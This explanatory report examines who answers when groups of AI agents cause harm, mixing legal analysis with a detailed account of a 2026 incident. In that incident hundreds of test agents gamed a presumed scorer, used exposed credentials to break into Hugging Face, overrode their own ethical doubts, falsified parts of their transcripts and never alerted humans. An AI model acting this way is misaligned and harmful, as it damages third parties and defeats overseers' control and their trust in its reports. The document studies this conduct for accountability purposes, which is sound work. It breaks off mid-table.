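# Who answers when a group of AI agents causes harm: responsibility and reputation for collectives of AI agents

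## What it means to hold a group of AI agents responsible

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision, taking actions such as sending messages, editing files, placing orders or moving money. Most agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a traveller who tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent picks a destination, searches for a hotel, keeps within a budget and books the flights.

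Companies increasingly run AI agents in groups, and agents from different companies increasingly deal with one another. A group can cause harm that no single agent aimed at or could have caused alone, and it is then unclear who should answer for it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists moral responsibility and legal liability for harms that no single AI system causes among the open questions.

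Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used products that met four conditions. Each had to do most of a task independently, break a broad objective into smaller ones, change something outside the conversation, and handle vague instructions on new tasks. The practical thresholds were modest: at least three uses of an outside tool without help, and permission to write to a computer.

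One model can run as thousands of agents at once, each with its own task and history. The distinction between an agent and the model it runs on therefore matters whenever someone proposes to punish, repair or distrust "the AI".

### Three kinds of group

Two or more agents are members of a collective, or group, if their actions combine to produce an outcome, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. The operator is the person or company that starts the agents and can stop them. The developer is the company that trained their underlying model. The same company is sometimes both operator and developer.

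The most familiar kind of group is a team under one operator. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that writes a financial report. Its orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others, has one agent find market news and company filings and another extract the revenue and income figures. A third agent, which can run code, analyses the trends, and the orchestrator combines the results. No member could have produced the report alone. The orchestrator is also a member of the team, despite its resemblance to a manager, and the operator can switch it off like the rest.

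A group can also consist of many copies of one model running in parallel. This is cheap because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, the enormous cost of training can be spread over millions of instances. Tomašev and colleagues argue that copies also coordinate better, since they are less likely to work against each other. But every copy shares the model's flaws, so agreement among a hundred copies is much less reassuring than agreement among a hundred independent agents. Unrelated products can share flaws too, since Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they studied depend on three families of model, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

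A group can also form when agents of different owners meet in a market or on a platform. In the Law Commission's holiday example, the traveller's agent may negotiate the price of a room with the hotel's agent. In a more troubling example from the same paper, the agents of two competitors collude on price without either company knowing. Such a group can form without anyone intending it, no orchestrator assigns its work, and each operator can stop only its own agents.

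Real groups mix these features. A team may consist entirely of copies, and it may trade with strangers.

### A payment to the wrong account

Suppose a company uses AI agents to handle its invoices. A planner reads each invoice and prepares the payment, a checker compares the payment with the invoice, and a payer sends the money. Then $90,000 goes to the wrong account.

In version A, the planner enters a wrong account number and the checker misses it. Either one acting correctly would have prevented the loss.

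Version B has no checker. Suppose the planner supplies the account number and the payer supplies the bank's code, and both get their part wrong. Either mistake alone would have lost the money.

To decide who caused a harm, lawyers usually begin with what the Law Commission calls factual causation, the "but for" test: would the harm have happened but for this conduct? In version A, both the planner's mistake and the checker's meet the test, because avoiding either one would have prevented the loss. One can insist that the planner caused the loss, because the error started there, or that the checker did, because catching such errors was its only job. Both answers are reasonable, and the facts give no grounds for choosing between them.

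The test does worse in Version B, where it picks out nobody even though mistakes caused the loss. The planner supplied the wrong number and the payer supplied the wrong code. Either mistake alone would have lost the money, so correcting only one would not have prevented the loss.

English judges can avoid this problem by using a principle called material contribution to damage, which they have so far applied mainly to industrial disease and clinical negligence. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, explain how the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal body, extended the discussion to AI in July 2026. The taskforce imagined two waste plants, one with human staff and one using an AI system, that negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river and together push the pollution past a threshold. The case matches version B if either plant's waste would have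 been enough by itself, and version A if it took both. Either way, the principle helps a victim win a claim where the "but for" test fails, but it does not settle how much of the loss each party caused. This report discusses the formulas that turn such cases into shares of blame alongside the view that each agent should answer for its own part.

### Cause, blame, liability and reputation

Part of the awkwardness comes from the word "responsible", which covers several different things.

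An agent is causally responsible for an outcome to the extent that the outcome depended on what it did, whether or not it is to blame. In version A, even the payer has some causal responsibility. It only carried out the instruction it received, but the money would not have moved if it had not sent it. The purpose of tracing causes is to help someone at the company decide whether to fix the planner, replace the checker or add a second check, and that decision does not depend on whether any of the agents deserves blame.

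Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022), in *Responsibility of AI Systems*, base their account of blame on three conditions that the philosophers Braham and van Hees proposed. The agent must be autonomous, act intentionally and be able to tell right from wrong; its action must be causally related to the outcome; and it must have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Their example is a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. If the brakes had failed and there were barriers on both sides of the road, the driving software had no alternative and is not to blame. If a building hid the pedestrian, the software may be excused because it didn't know the pedestrian was there, though perhaps not if it could have asked a nearby car or camera for a better view.

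The planner in the invoice case clearly meets the causal condition, and it probably had the opportunity to read the number correctly. It is much more doubtful that any current software can tell right from wrong in the relevant sense. Among people, blame serves largely as a deterrent, because the prospect of being blamed makes them careful. Blaming an agent that does not respond to that prospect achieves little.

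Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or submit to another legal remedy, and its main purpose here is compensation. It determines whether the company can recover the $90,000, either from a supplier or developer if it runs the agents itself, or from the firm it hired to run them. Liability can fall on someone who is not much to blame. For example, the Law Commission notes that product liability law puts the burden on whoever in the supply chain is best able to reduce the harm and insure against it.

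Reputation is a record of past conduct that others use to decide whether to trust someone or something. It helps them predict future conduct, and it too does not require blame. A checker that misses one wrong number in twenty is a poor checker, whatever the reason. A good record can be just as useful, since it lets a company entrust agents with larger payments under less supervision.

### Who could answer, and how

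Responsibility could fall on a member, the collective, the operator or the developer. In the invoice case, the member is the planner, the checker or the payer, the collective is the agents as a group, the operator is the company that put them to work, and the developer is the company that trained their model. The Law Commission also includes data suppliers, firms that build a model into other software, and firms that only sell the resulting product among those who might be liable.

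The distinction between operator and supplier is also less clear than it sounds. Staufer and colleagues describe platforms on which a business assembles its own agents from templates. Both the platform and the business shape the finished agent, though the business cannot inspect the model and the platform cannot foresee every way the agent will be used.

Companies and people can answer for harm by paying, apologising, changing their practices or losing a licence. Neither a collective of AI agents nor any of its members owns anything to pay with. According to an opinion essay in Undark (2026), an AI agent can simulate regret but also cannot truly bear a sanction, repair the damage or apologise.

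*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) takes a more practical approach and lists the purposes of sanctions: deterring others, satisfying a human wish for retribution, removing a faulty agent from service, and reform. Removal and reform don't require the software to suffer, only somebody who can switch it off or alter it. Deterrence is harder, and the paper cites the argument that an AI without property has nothing to lose but could be deterred if the law let it own something. The Law Commission lists the complexity of letting AI hold funds as a reason against giving it legal personality, the status that allows a company to own property and be sued.

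Without such a change, software can "answer" in a handful of ways, and they do not all reach the same thing.

- Correction. The operator changes an agent's instructions or reverses what it did. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) recommends a means of rolling back consequential actions, though a bank transfer may be beyond recall.
- Loss of permissions. The planner might keep reading invoices but no longer enter account numbers. This can reach one member and leave the others alone.
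- Shutdown. This sounds simple, but Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in only 20 of their 30 products. On some business platforms the only choice is to stop every agent at once, so an operator who wants to remove the checker has to remove the team.
- Retraining. The developer changes the model, and so changes every agent that later runs on the new version, including those that did nothing wrong.
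- A worse record. Others trust the agent less or refuse to deal with it. Leibo and colleagues warn that an agent could escape this by copying itself and acquiring fresh credentials.

All of these depend on a person or company that can change the software, withhold access or keep the record. Holding an agent responsible therefore doesn't fully remove the need for a human or company behind it.

### The responsibility gap

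Sometimes no person can be held responsible for the harm, or it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces the term "responsibility gap" to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who coined it in 2004. Manufacturers traditionally answer for defects in their products, but Matthias worried that they no longer control what a machine does once it can learn. Society must then either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for its behaviour, he argued.

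*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes two uses of the term "responsibility gap". In AI ethics, the gap arises because the decision was made by a machine, which is not a moral agent. In the study of group decisions, it arises because a group is responsible for an outcome although no individual member is. A collective of AI agents can have both gaps, whereas a committee of people can have only the second, since its members are at least the kind of beings one can blame.

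Porter, Ryan and colleagues describe the "many hands" problem, in which so many parties influence an AI system that it becomes very hard to hold any of them responsible. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds that when agents trigger one another's actions, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers.

An insurer could refund the $90,000 and still leave four gaps in responsibility open. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified audits of harm by groups of agents, describes them as gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Roughly, there may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the conduct to those it affected, no public account of it, and nobody who takes on the duty of preventing the next case.

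A gap in liability is not always a problem. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that injures a baby even though its makers tested it rigorously and followed every standard. If they took all reasonable precautions, they may have breached no duty, and then nobody is liable in negligence, as already happens with some harm that people cause. The Commission asks whether a particular gap is unsatisfactory, given what liability is for.

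Whether there is a responsibility gap depends on the rules. In version B, nobody answers for the $90,000 if the rules hold a party responsible only when its action was a "but for" cause of the loss. There is no gap if whoever runs the agents must bear the losses those agents cause, whatever the planner and the payer did.

There are four competing views on who should answer for harm caused by a group of AI agents. The simplest is that the operator should answer, because it chose to run the agents and can stop them. The second is that all the companies involved should be liable together, so that the victim need not work out whose agent did what. Srinivasan (2026) lists this as one option for harm caused by agents from several developers. The third is that each agent should answer for its own part, and be corrected or given a worse record in proportion to its share of the blame. The fourth is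 that the group should answer as a single body, much as a company does, because a group can have aims and abilities that none of its members has.

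## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was both the developer of the agents' models and the operator of the agents, but it had not told them to attack anyone. They belonged to a larger group of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the attack from the agents' messages and transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their account is detailed enough to test the four views on a real case.

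### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could break into software. Each task specified a weakness in a program, and the agent had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. In an estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks this was impossible, which ExploitGym's designers had not intended.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. While looking for ways to cheat, some of those with impossible tasks noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all used. On the evening of 8 July one agent left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

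The agents soon worked out the hidden data without solving the tasks, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified weakness. Much of what the agents did over the following days was an attempt to fool this scorer, though as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check.

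The agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought its private data might show how the scorer worked. On 9 July, the agent that had started the board asked whether anyone had login credentials for the site. The next day, another agent found some exposed on the internet and posted them. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to read private data from a Hugging Face server. A second agent confirmed the discovery, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. That afternoon, another agent gained deeper access and began to coordinate the rest. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around that time took part.

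Most of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs, but do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. The intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to a Hugging Face statement summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

### How the agents divided the work

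One agent became a leader without being appointed. It arrived about ten hours after the board began, with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer before having to submit an answer. The founder sent it a file of notes. It became an orchestrator and organised projects involving hundreds of agents. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed on part of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it.

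Most of the assignments this agent sent concerned ways of fooling the scorer. It also sent some for the attack on Hugging Face once that was under way, but other agents led the attack, so calling this one the ringleader would be misleading. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, as the agents leading the attack became more active.

The orchestrator also used long-running agents as recruiters, to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to try experiments that could ruin their own tasks. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that its own task was already lost and that the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent apparently gave in. In an earlier case, an agent announced a risky experiment and never posted again, and the others warned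 against repeating it.

These volunteers mostly helped with the cheating projects, and their link to the break-in is indirect. The attack grew out of the same search for information about the scorer, and it relied on a group already used to sharing discoveries and taking assignments. It is a hard question, even for humans, how much responsibility an agent should bear for helping to build such a group if it took no direct part in the break-in.

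The agents also developed rules. They used "hold" to ask others to pause and "veto" to block an action, and they named an "owner" for some shared resources. The rules sometimes worked. In one case, an agent waited for an absent owner, announced a countdown and acted only when nobody objected. In another, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a more serious step, received none and went ahead.

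Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, so that others could check that the same agent had written them. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and had signed 429 messages. Signing helped agents identify each other, although at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

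### Motives, refusals and one veto

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment, on the morning of 11 July. The model labelled the reasons each agent had written for joining, and one agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
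| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or computers that the group could share | 66 |
| Looking around in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| A direct assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent was supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of the joiners wanted information about the scorer, and most seem to have decided for themselves that Hugging Face was a good place to look. Only a quarter had a direct assignment, so orders from coordinators cannot explain most of the participation. A wish to help other agents cannot explain it either, since that was the least common reason. The numbers are rough because the investigators did not have time to check the labels. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what drove its behaviour.

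The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. The investigators describe one agent that noticed what another agent was doing, concluded that it was malicious and declined to take part. A different agent kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because it thought the ethical risk was too great.

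The group also restrained one of its members. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. Judging by the name in the transcript, the agent that vetoed the email had also found the Hugging Face credentials. If so, it did as much as any agent to make the attack possible and also prevented a further wrong, so a record of only one of these acts would misrepresent how it behaves.

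No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some decided it was not their task, and others saw no easy way to report the problem and did not look for one. A few agents raised their concerns on the message board instead, as though it were the proper authority.

These details bear on the conditions for blame that Dastani and Yazdanpanah adopt. One agent stayed out, which is some evidence that the others had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Many of them also described the attack as wrong, unlike the planner in the invoice case, but it is much less clear that writing this amounts to understanding right and wrong. When almost every agent writes down the objection and then carries on, the fault may lie more in the model they share than in any individual agent.

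### One model behind most of the agents

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Probably no single member of the group was indispensable. Other agents in the same test had started a smaller message board about five hours before the founder started its own. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. Two agents also thought of a personal mailbox about five hours apart, apparently independently. If the founder had never posted, another agent would quite likely have done much the same thing.

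The model's training may also help explain why agents accepted work from strangers. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Wijk and colleagues could not pursue this, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. The question matters for responsibility because, if training taught the agents to treat one another's requests as instructions, then people made the decision that most needs correcting, and they made it months before the attack.

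OpenAI says that after the incident it deactivated and encrypted the research model and withdrew it from research use. This is the harshest sanction anyone has imposed on the agents, and it affected every agent running on that model, whatever each had done.

### Matching messages to agents

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. They received about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, most of which were fragments of files. No human could have read all of this in the time available, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis.

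To check how complete the transcripts were, they took a random sample of 100 messages and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages, even though the agents in the group chose their own names and could post under anyone else's. For six more, it found an agent that had probably written the message, or written a program that sent it, but could not find the action itself. One message remained unexplained.

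But it depended heavily on OpenAI's cooperation. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, and OpenAI's check suggested that these covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They received the near-complete set for their third visit, in mid-August. Hugging Face could see what happened on its own servers, but it could not have matched messages to agents in this way without OpenAI's private records.

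Knowing who wrote a message can show which agent posted the stolen credentials, but not whether another agent would have found them an hour later. Finding that out would require rerunning events without the first agent, and the investigators could not even query the research model. Tracing a failure to the agent that caused it is therefore harder in general than the figure of 93 out of 100 suggests.

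Wijk and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in their investigation. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts, and the same model ran about 5% of the attackers. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, some communication took place outside the main board, and the investigators had to estimate when individual actions happened. Agents had also falsified parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale as far as the investigators could tell.

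OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Their agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, so the account is far more informative about what the agents did than about whether the company was negligent.

### The authorities pursue OpenAI

On 3 August, more than three weeks before the investigators published their analysis of the agents' roles, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They said that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, including laws on consumer protection and data privacy. They asked the company to preserve its records and to stop running tests of this kind until it could show that it could control them, and they demanded that it protect whistleblowers.

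The letter refers throughout to a single "agent" that escaped and attacked Hugging Face to steal an answer key. Wijk and colleagues later found that hundreds of agents were involved, and that getting information about the scorer was a more important motive than stealing the key. The correction makes little difference to the officials' complaint that OpenAI had run a dangerous test without adequate control.

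California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", placeholders for parties the state has not named. Bonta describes "swarms" of agents in the complaint, but he calls the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

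The state makes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models under strict control. The second is public nuisance, or interference with rights a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's testing poses a continuing danger to computers connected to the internet. In support, he says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's summary of the complaint.

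Both claims are about OpenAI's own conduct, so the state should not have to prove which agent did what. The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices, remove the danger, return any money or property it obtained improperly and give up any resulting profits. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total would depend on how many violations the court counts. The state is not seeking damages for Hugging Face.

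OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Pusateri said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes that OpenAI cooperated constructively and accuses it of withholding information about other incidents. If other companies struggle with the same problem, Pusateri's argument may affect how much care was reasonable, but it does not suggest that anyone other than OpenAI should answer for these agents.

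A public interest law nonprofit has also sued OpenAI in California, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. It seeks to hold the company liable for failing to restrain hundreds of agents that it argues OpenAI knew were out of control. The latest reported development in the state's case is a 22 November newsletter in which Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The allegations remain unproven.

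### What remains undecided

The operator was easy to identify in this case because one company had trained the models, launched the agents and controlled the computers they ran on. Even a complete victory for California would not settle who should answer if the 700 agents had belonged to 50 companies. It also would not settle what happens when an operator takes every reasonable precaution and its agents still do harm, because Bonta argues that OpenAI ignored clear warnings.

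The lawsuits will probably not settle how to divide responsibility among the members either. Removing almost any one of the 700 agents would not have stopped the attack, so nearly all of them escape responsibility under the "but for" test, as both agents do in version B of the invoice case. The agent that found the credentials and the agents that coordinated the attack contributed more than most, but nobody has shown that the attack depended on any of them. An equal split would blame an agent that joined for a few minutes as much as one that directed others for hours.

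The group had abilities that its members lacked. Wijk and colleagues think it reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some experiments required one agent to sacrifice its own task so that others could learn from the result, which a lone agent cannot do. However, the group had not found a general way past the scorer by 13 July, and the investigators could not tell how much of its coordination was useful.

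It is also unclear whether the agents were one group with changing members or several groups that used the same methods. The answer affects which agents a penalty or a bad reputation would fall on. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, and agents in the next round of tests had built new ones by 8 July. After 13 July a later set of agents rediscovered the main board and adopted the first agents' practice of signing messages. The veto over the email shows that the group could sometimes control its own members, but the attack ended only after most of the agents had stopped running and Hugging Face had shut out the rest.

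## The view that the operator should answer

Investigators could not tell whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face were one group or several. On the simplest view of responsibility, this makes no difference, because OpenAI ran all the agents and should therefore answer for what they did.

### The case for the operator

Someone who is harmed needs a person or company to sue. An AI agent is neither, and giving it legal personality might not help much. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that the law has treated non-human things, including Hindu idols and rivers, as persons for two thousand years. Each had human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. A victim of an AI agent with legal personality would still have to look for a human.

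The operator is usually the obvious party to hold responsible. It chose the agents, gave them access to the bank account or the email system, profits from their work and can stop them. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. An operator often meets both criteria, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to read its agents' logs and limit their permissions.

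Holding the operator responsible also spares the victim from working out which agent did what. Suppose the company in the invoice case had hired a bookkeeping firm to run the planner, the checker and the payer. The company would make its claim against the firm, whichever agents made the mistakes. The firm would still want to know which agent to fix, but the company's claim would not depend on that.

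Companies that blame their software have so far had little success. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. The court rejected Google's defence that users could check the answers themselves. Each case was about a single system that made false statements, so neither court had to consider a group.

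### Negligence, vicarious liability and duties that stay put

The July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sets out how English law would deal with harm that nobody caused deliberately. It does not bind judges, but few cases about AI have reached the courts, and a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expects the statement to be highly influential.

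If the victim has a contract with the operator, the contract will usually decide who pays. The bookkeeping firm's client would start there. A stranger has no contract and needs another basis for a claim.

The main legal claim against an operator is negligence. The victim has to show that the operator owed a duty of care, that it was less careful than it should have been, and that this caused foreseeable harm. Mandagere (2026) writes in *You could be liable for not using AI* that a court will often look at how the operator chose and tested the system, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. American law has a similar rule for people who act through others. Kolt quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of that law, which makes a principal liable for negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". He suggests a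 comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply this rule to groups. An operator that carelessly picks the first agent may be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then picks others to do parts of the job, the operator's fault is more likely to be negligent supervision. Higher stakes require more supervision, so they think an agent that designs a public library and orders the materials needs more than one that books a holiday.

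Looking at the operator instead of the agents also resolves part of the puzzle about causation. In version B of the invoice case, neither agent's mistake passes the "but for" test, but the bookkeeping firm's decision to send $90,000 without a checker probably does. Version A is harder for the victim because the firm did have a checker. A court would want to know how often the checker missed errors and whether the firm knew.

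Poor records may count against the operator too. Mandagere describes a principle under which English judges treat a claimant's evidence generously if the defendant's breach of duty made the facts hard to prove. An operator that should have logged its agents' messages but didn't could lose a case it might have won with better records.

The second route is vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for a wrong that an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The taskforce concluded that English law does not allow this rule to be applied to AI agents, even though they do the work of employees. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that vicarious liability requires one person who is liable for the wrong and another who answers for that person. An AI tool is not a person and cannot be liable, so its operator cannot be vicariously liable for what it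 does.

Vicarious liability still applies when a human employee is careless with AI. If a clerk at the bookkeeping firm switched off the checker to save time, the firm would answer for the clerk's negligence. The firm would not be vicariously liable if the planner misread a number and no human was at fault.

Applying the employment rule unchanged to software could also backfire, because an employer's liability depends partly on how much control it has over the worker. Kolt quotes a warning that operators could avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

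The third route is a non-delegable duty, which its holder cannot escape by giving the work to someone else. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) traces its main features to a 2013 Supreme Court case, *Woodland v Essex County Council*. If a school or care home owes someone such a duty and hires a contractor for an integral part of the work, it remains liable when the contractor's negligence harms that person.

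In the taskforce's example, an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, buys an AI diagnostic tool from an outside developer, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has undertaken to provide. According to Mishcon de Reya, a body with such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. The trust could then ask a court to make the developer contribute.

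This is the closest English law comes to the view that the operator should always answer. It should make no difference whether the trust used one diagnostic tool or a team of twenty agents, since the duty to the patient is the same. But Bishop and Richards-Gaskin note that such duties are rare. Most companies owe no such duty to the strangers their agents deal with online.

### California's ban on one defence

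In October 2025 California's governor signed AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. Under this law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may no longer argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The law was mostly a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's June 2025 analysis, *AB 316* (2025), found no defendant who had won with this argument, though it cited Air Canada as one that had tried. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that judges might read the bill as banning any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence were still allowed, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316*. The final version still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability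 and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

So under AB 316, an operator in California cannot defend itself by arguing that its agents acted on their own. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what they did, or that another company was more at fault. Both arguments are more plausible when many agents interact than when one acts alone. The victim must also still prove every part of the claim, and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that the bill does not make this any easier. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban on this defense "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

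### Judging conduct rather than intentions

Some legal rules depend on what a defendant knew or intended, which makes them awkward to apply to software. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Suppose an AI agent publishes a made-up accusation that a public figure committed a crime. It is doubtful that the agent knew anything in the sense the law requires, and its operator may never have seen the accusation. Companies could then escape liability by having software do things they would be liable for if an employee did them.

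Ayres and Balkin (2024) offer two ways to prevent this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. One is to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The other is to ignore intentions and apply an objective standard, which usually means asking whether the people behind the program took reasonable care. Courts already apply an objective standard to people in negligence cases, where a driver who meant no harm can still be liable for driving badly.

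The law sometimes makes liability depend on intentions in order to protect people's freedom. If speakers were liable for every honest mistake, they might be afraid to say true and important things. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason doesn't apply to today's AI programs, which have no political liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. They conclude that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent".

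They describe three ways people could be liable. First, a person who uses an AI agent can answer for what it does on their behalf, much as an employer answers for an employee. Second, a person can be liable for carelessly designing, training or supervising an agent. Third, a person can be liable for hosting an agent that creates foreseeable risks for others.

The first of these goes further than the English taskforce does. Suppose the bookkeeping firm carefully chose and tested its planner, and the planner still misread a number that any competent bookkeeper would have read correctly. The firm might win if the court asked only whether it had been careful, but it would lose if the court held the planner's work to a bookkeeper's standard and attributed the mistake to the firm. Ayres and Balkin do not always take the stronger position. For defamation, they ask whether the designers were negligent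 and reject a comparison between the model and a careless journalist.

Their premise that AI agents lack intentions is also easier to dispute than it was in 2024. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote down their reasons and pursued their plans for days. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed strategies. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, which they think it can do without making the system a legal person. Ayres and Balkin's main conclusion doesn't depend on the premise, because an objective standard works whether or not the agent has intentions.

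*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) raises a different objection, that the law governing human agents should not apply directly to AI agents. It recommends using that law as a list of harms to avoid, such as agents exceeding their authority. This advice is more useful to people who build agents than to a court that has to decide who pays.

### Dogs with owners, and wolves

A proposal from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compares AI systems to animals instead of employees. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Farrar (2026) reported in October that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain had adapted it from medieval English law, which distinguished between safe dogs, dangerous dogs, foxes and wolves. The proposal sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether someone can be held accountable for them.

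| | Someone is accountable | Nobody clearly is |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that advises businesses | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers copy and modify |
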